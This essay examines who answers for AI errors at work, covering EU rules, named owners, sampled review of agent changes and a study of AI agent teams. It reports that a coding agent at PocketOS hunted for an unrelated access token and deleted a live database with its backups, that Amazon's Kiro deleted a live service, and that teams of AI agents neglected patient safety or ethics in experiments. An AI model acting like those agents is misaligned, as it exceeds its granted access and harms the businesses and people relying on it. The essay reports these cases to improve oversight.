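The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that EU safety law already covers (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). One reason for the delay is that the technical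 standards explaining how companies should comply weren't ready.

Providers and deployers must already take measures to support AI literacy among staff who work with AI, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The original law was slightly stronger, requiring them to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The duty isn't limited to high-risk systems, so in the EU the warehouse firm would have to do something to help its analyst understand what the assistant gets wrong.

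### Who pays the victim

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but it doesn't compensate anyone. A separate proposal from 2022, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue. If an employer breaks its oversight duty and its AI system rejects a good candidate, she can normally win damages only by proving that the missing oversight led to the rejection, which is very hard with an opaque system. Under the directive, courts could in some circumstances have presumed this connection unless the employer disproved it, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The candidate would still have had to show that the employer was at fault.

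The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. Candidates like her will depend on national law and on existing rules against discrimination, which also ease the burden of proof in some cases.

The EU has kept its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order disclosure and presume a defect when the technology makes proof too difficult. But the directive compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost personal data. The firm that rented the warehouse would get nothing from it and would have to check what it can claim under its contract with the vendor.

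## Workplace arrangements that bring control and accountability together

The warehouse firm has to decide for itself who should check a rent figure, because no regulator will tell it. Employers with loan systems or coding agents have more rules to follow, but they too decide who gets the information, authority and time to check. They can give more control to the person who answers for the work, or make whoever already has control answer for it.

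### A name for every decision

Management advice often starts with naming an owner. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked a panel of AI experts whether "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail", and 72% of the 29 who responded agreed, according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026). Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore worried that talk of agents "deciding" helps firms escape blame, and described the result as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, and Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought treating agents as autonomous might be fine when the stakes are lower.

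Elizabeth Renieris and her three co-authors, who wrote up the panel's answers, recommend naming a human accountable for every decision, because courts, regulators and boards need someone to hold responsible. They also recommend governing the whole system, including the developers, the company that uses the agent and the people who decided what to use it for.

It is hard to give one person both accountability for an AI agent's work and control over it. Suppose an agent answers 2,000 customer questions a day and the company makes one employee accountable for every answer. Reviewing each for a minute would take her more than 33 hours a day, so she would be accountable for answers she never saw. SmarterArticles argues that naming someone is far easier than building a working system of shared responsibility, and that a court or a newspaper will look for the name first. A company that names an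 accountable person without giving her control may therefore make her a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures she had little power to prevent.

The two recommendations fit together better if each named person answers for a choice they actually made. An executive can answer for buying the agent, an engineer for its permissions, and the head of customer service for which questions the agent may settle alone. Before naming an owner, the company can ask whether that person could switch the agent off without anyone's approval and pay for more checking if the error rate rose. If not, the company should name someone more senior who could.

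McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* proposes a similar split. The people who build and tune the agents answer for accuracy and safeguards, and at least one person in each part of the business oversees how it uses them. That person also decides when an agent is ready to move from "intern" to "supervisor". These job titles are unfortunate, because in firms that put AI on the organisation chart, managers checked less carefully when it was labelled an employee. McKinsey's proposal is consultants' advice and the panel's is expert opinion, so neither is evidence that companies with named owners make fewer mistakes.

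An owner with full authority can still lack control. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a platform for car rental businesses that Jeremy Crane founded and runs. His coding agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into mismatched credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and searched for an access token until it found one in an unrelated file. The deletion wiped out the company's live database and backups.

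Crane clearly had to answer to his customers, and he was still restoring the service 30 hours later. More sign-off from him at the start wouldn't have helped, because the task he approved was harmless. He needed limits on what the agent could reach, such as keeping backups where its credentials didn't work.

### Answering for a batch

A company with many AI agents has to work out which decisions need a person. MIT CISR, a research centre for information systems, developed a matrix that sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. It uses the example of the telecoms company One New Zealand, which had more than 50 AI agents in early 2026. Sebastian, Weill and colleagues (2026) report that agents resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in the company's app. One New Zealand concluded that having a person answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it. Thinking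 up marketing campaigns is much more ambiguous, but a bad idea does little harm, so AI can help there too.

The 60% figure shows that the agents handle many questions, but not how many answers were right, and some customers may have given up. Someone at the company should therefore be accountable for the safeguards and for measuring how well they work, even if nobody is accountable for each reply.

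Romanchuk and Bondar recommend something similar for software teams whose agents produce more changes than people can check. They argue that individual responsibility breaks down, but they consider only decisions that are irreversible or have serious consequences if wrong, and they assume that a person has to approve each change and that nobody owns a batch of changes. Giving each batch an owner removes the second assumption. The owner doesn't claim to understand every change, but she decides how many to read, when to stop a release and how to undo one, and she answers for those decisions.

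The team with 60 changes a day shows how much the owner can know. After reading the ten riskiest changes properly, its reviewers had time for eight of the other 50, chosen at random. Suppose the reviewers recognise every fault they read, and the owner holds back the whole batch whenever those eight include a faulty change. She will hold it back on about 60% of days if five of the 50 are faulty, but on only 16% of days if one is.

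Over a week, the reviewers read 40 of 250 changes. If 25 are faulty, five each day, the reviewers have about a 1% chance of finding none all week. But on about 40% of days the sample would miss all five, so around ten of the 25 would still go live. Sampling therefore works well for noticing that the agents have become less reliable, but it is a poor way to stop a particular bad change, so someone still needs to read every change that could do serious damage.

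A customer harmed by a change nobody read may find the arrangement unsatisfying, because the owner can explain why she thought checking a sample was enough, but not why that change went wrong. The system she owns can also change. BCG warns that organisations often give an agent more autonomy or new capabilities when it does well, and that these upgrades may not trigger a full review. An owner who agreed to answer for an agent that drafts refunds should get the chance to refuse when someone wants it to issue them.

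### What a record can prove

Owners and reviewers also need a way to show that they did their part. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared what the makers of coding agents promise in their documentation with what their contracts demand. They examined documentation for four tools, along with 18 policy documents from seven providers. For each of nine steps, from assigning a task to putting the result into use, they recorded who may act, who acted, who has to check, who bears the consequences and what record remains.

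Two of the four tools require a person to be involved before an agent's change joins the main program. A third only advises it. The fourth can let an agent approve the change if the risk is below a threshold that a person set earlier. Cursor's contract makes the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion, but its documentation describes the product doing this evaluation and recording it as an approval. If a faulty change gets through, the user answers for a check that Cursor's software carried out.

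Farrag and Saber found no documented record of whether the user did the checking the contract requires. GitHub's audit log, for instance, shows that someone submitted a review but not its outcome. Their study covers only published documents, so it can't show what developers do. Other readers tested its eight claims that something was missing and refuted five, and the current version keeps the other three. Companies can also keep better records than their suppliers describe.

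For the warehouse memo, such records could look like this:

| Step | Who checks | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant drafts the memo | The analyst compares each figure with its source | The lease clause next to the rent |
| The analyst forwards it | The manager opens the source for any yearly cost above $100,000 | A list of figures the analyst didn't check |
| The manager signs | A committee member asks about one figure in each memo | The signed version and the assistant's draft |

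The lease clause is the most useful of these because "$41,000 per month" beside a figure for a quarter makes the error easy to see, whereas people can tick a box marked "checked" without looking.

Ideally, a company works out these checks before it installs the software. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) offers a method based on the idea that at least one person must have both decisive control over an outcome and an informed understanding of it. Designers list the kinds of system involved, such as a chatbot or an agent that carries out a whole workflow, and the roles people have, such as operator, supervisor or auditor. For each combination, they ask where responsibility could get lost and write a requirement to prevent it.

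If the warehouse firm were planning an agent that submits budget forms, one row would pair the agent with the manager who supervises it. The manager could stop a form but would see only the total, so he would control the form without understanding it. The requirement might be that the agent can't submit a form until he has seen the source of its largest figure. Listing the combinations helps because designers might otherwise consider only the analyst, who no longer sees the form.

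In a user study, experts rated the requirements this method produced higher than those from a standard approach on six of seven quality measures. Most participants were students, and Mao and colleagues haven't yet validated the method on real industrial projects. The ratings also cover only the quality of the written requirements. A firm could write an excellent requirement that a manager inspect each source and still give him so many other documents to review that he has no time to do it.

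### Help for people who can't change the answer

A reviewer who can reject the AI's work mostly needs evidence, such as the clause shown beside the figure. Bankers who relay a refusal have to deliver it even if they can see that it is wrong, so reasons the customer can act on would help them more, provided they are the real reasons. SmarterArticles notes that one worker interviewed by Lee and colleagues said a system that gives only a refusal makes the educational part of the job "really hard". The German bank already generated reasons, but its consultants hid them because many made no sense.

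An exception channel gives the banker some influence over the decision. She could report that an applicant's bankruptcy followed a flood, and someone with authority over the loan would have to respond. But if branch staff sent in 40 exceptions a month and the credit team never reversed a refusal, the channel would make no difference. The bank could tell staff how many refusals were reversed, and this would also show the credit team which circumstances the system keeps missing.

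When software assigns shifts, crew members have a different problem, because a single assignment rarely looks unfair. Suppose eight people share 40 bar shifts in a month, and one of them gets 16 when an even split would be five each. Someone who sees only his own roster can't tell, but a monthly table of everyone's shifts would show it. The manager might reply that the system deliberately favours faster workers. The crew could then argue with the manager about that policy, which is more useful than wondering about the software. But the table would also reveal who the slower workers are, so the crew should have a say in whether to publish names.

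These ideas come mostly from asking workers what they need. A bank could test them by adding the exception channel in half its branches and comparing reversals, complaints and later defaults.

### A safety lead for a team of AI agents

Teams of AI agents can also lose track of who is responsible. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where safety and cost conflicted. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000.

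No one could both catch 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost within the limit. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even with no false alarms, the average cost would be $1,445. The agents had to decide which goal to give up, and a missed case was fatal.

Each team had an AI project manager and eight AI programmers, all running on the same model. The manager assigned each programmer one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program detected a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. The researchers then tried various ways to close it.

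| Change to the team | Effect on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Reviewers approve each part, even with instructions to look for safety problems | Didn't close the gap |
| Every programmer is told to take personal responsibility for safety | Didn't close the gap |
| Group chat | Helped somewhat with the two most capable models |
| The manager writes a safety document for everyone | Modest and inconsistent |
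| One programmer becomes safety lead and may edit any file | Worked with three models, uneven with two |
| Safety lead and safety document together | Worked with all five |

Agents in the ordinary teams ran the whole program on real data less often, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but the gap shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. The safety document seems to have worked differently, by making the agents more cautious about their own parts.

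Although this is good evidence of diffusion of responsibility on the sepsis task, another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour from the transcripts, already knowing how each program had turned out. It had to quote evidence for every judgement, but knowing the outcome may still have influenced which evidence it picked out. The lead and the document together were again the most reliable remedy on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. On that task, though, diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap with only one of the five models.

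On a third task, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With one model, Claude Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did. Adding an ethics lead from outside the chain of command, with authority over the team, made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's.

The studies tested no people, and every agent was a version of Claude, but the teams failed in a familiar way. Each programmer stuck to the assigned part, much as an employee might after being told that another department's work is none of her business. The warehouse analyst and her manager also each had a part, and nobody had the job of asking whether the memo as a whole made sense. Employers often tell everyone to take responsibility for safety, but this seems likely to achieve little if nobody has the job of testing the whole.

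Unlike the AI safety lead, which could rewrite any file without colleagues resenting it, human safety staff can often only object, and doing so may hurt their chances of promotion. NASA had safety staff, but they weren't part of the decision to launch Challenger in 1986. The presidential commission on the disaster found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference the evening before the launch, when engineers warned about the cold.

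People may also relax when they know a colleague is in charge of safety, and the lead's title makes her an obvious person to blame when something fails. An employer could test whether a lead helps by giving some teams a lead and others none, then planting errors that appear only when the parts of the work are combined, such as a monthly rent in a column of quarterly costs.

### Time and credit for checking

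Companies often add a reviewer after a failure. Amazon did so after its coding agent Kiro deleted a live service in December 2025. In February 2026 the company said its new safeguards included mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Amazon had never extended its two-person rule to agents, and the new review partly corrects that. A colleague can now question broad permissions before anyone uses them.

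But approving an agent's access isn't the same as approving what it does with that access. The colleague has to imagine what the agent might try, which is hard to do well, and she has her own work to do. If Amazon gave its engineers no extra time for these reviews, some reviews will become a formality.

An employer can work out what proper checking would cost. The warehouse analyst handles 30 memos a day at five minutes each. Looking up the rent in the lease would add two minutes per memo, or an hour a day. If her time costs the firm $60 an hour and she works 250 days a year, the extra checking would cost $15,000 a year. The lost $300,000 would have paid for 20 years of it. If the firm doesn't want to pay for the extra hour, she can check 21 memos properly in the 150 minutes she spends now, and someone senior has to decide what happens to the other nine.

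The sum assumes that she would always catch the error, and most memos have less at stake than a warehouse lease. The main advantage of doing the sum is that a manager has to decide openly. A manager who looks at the figures and keeps the target at thirty should answer for the errors that follow.

Giving people credit for checking is harder. If the six readers of the supplier report recorded the extra hours they spent on it, the company would see that it had lost time overall, and the operations manager would have a reason to check the delivery times himself. But people dislike filling in timesheets, and a company might use the records to cut the time spent checking, the same danger Star and Strauss saw for nurses.

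If an employer rewards reviewers for the errors they find, reviewers can report trivial ones. The employer can measure their work more fairly by planting errors and counting both the ones they catch and their false alarms. It could also reward time spent reading, but reviewers might then read slowly.

Some evidence suggests that attentive review reduces defects. Farrag and Saber cite research on three open-source projects in which components that got little participation in review had more defects after release. But people may neglect components that are unpleasant to work on, which would produce both the thin reviews and the defects. Even so, a team lead who wants time for review can cite this research when asking for fewer changes a day, and will probably need to, because everyone else can see how fast the agents work.
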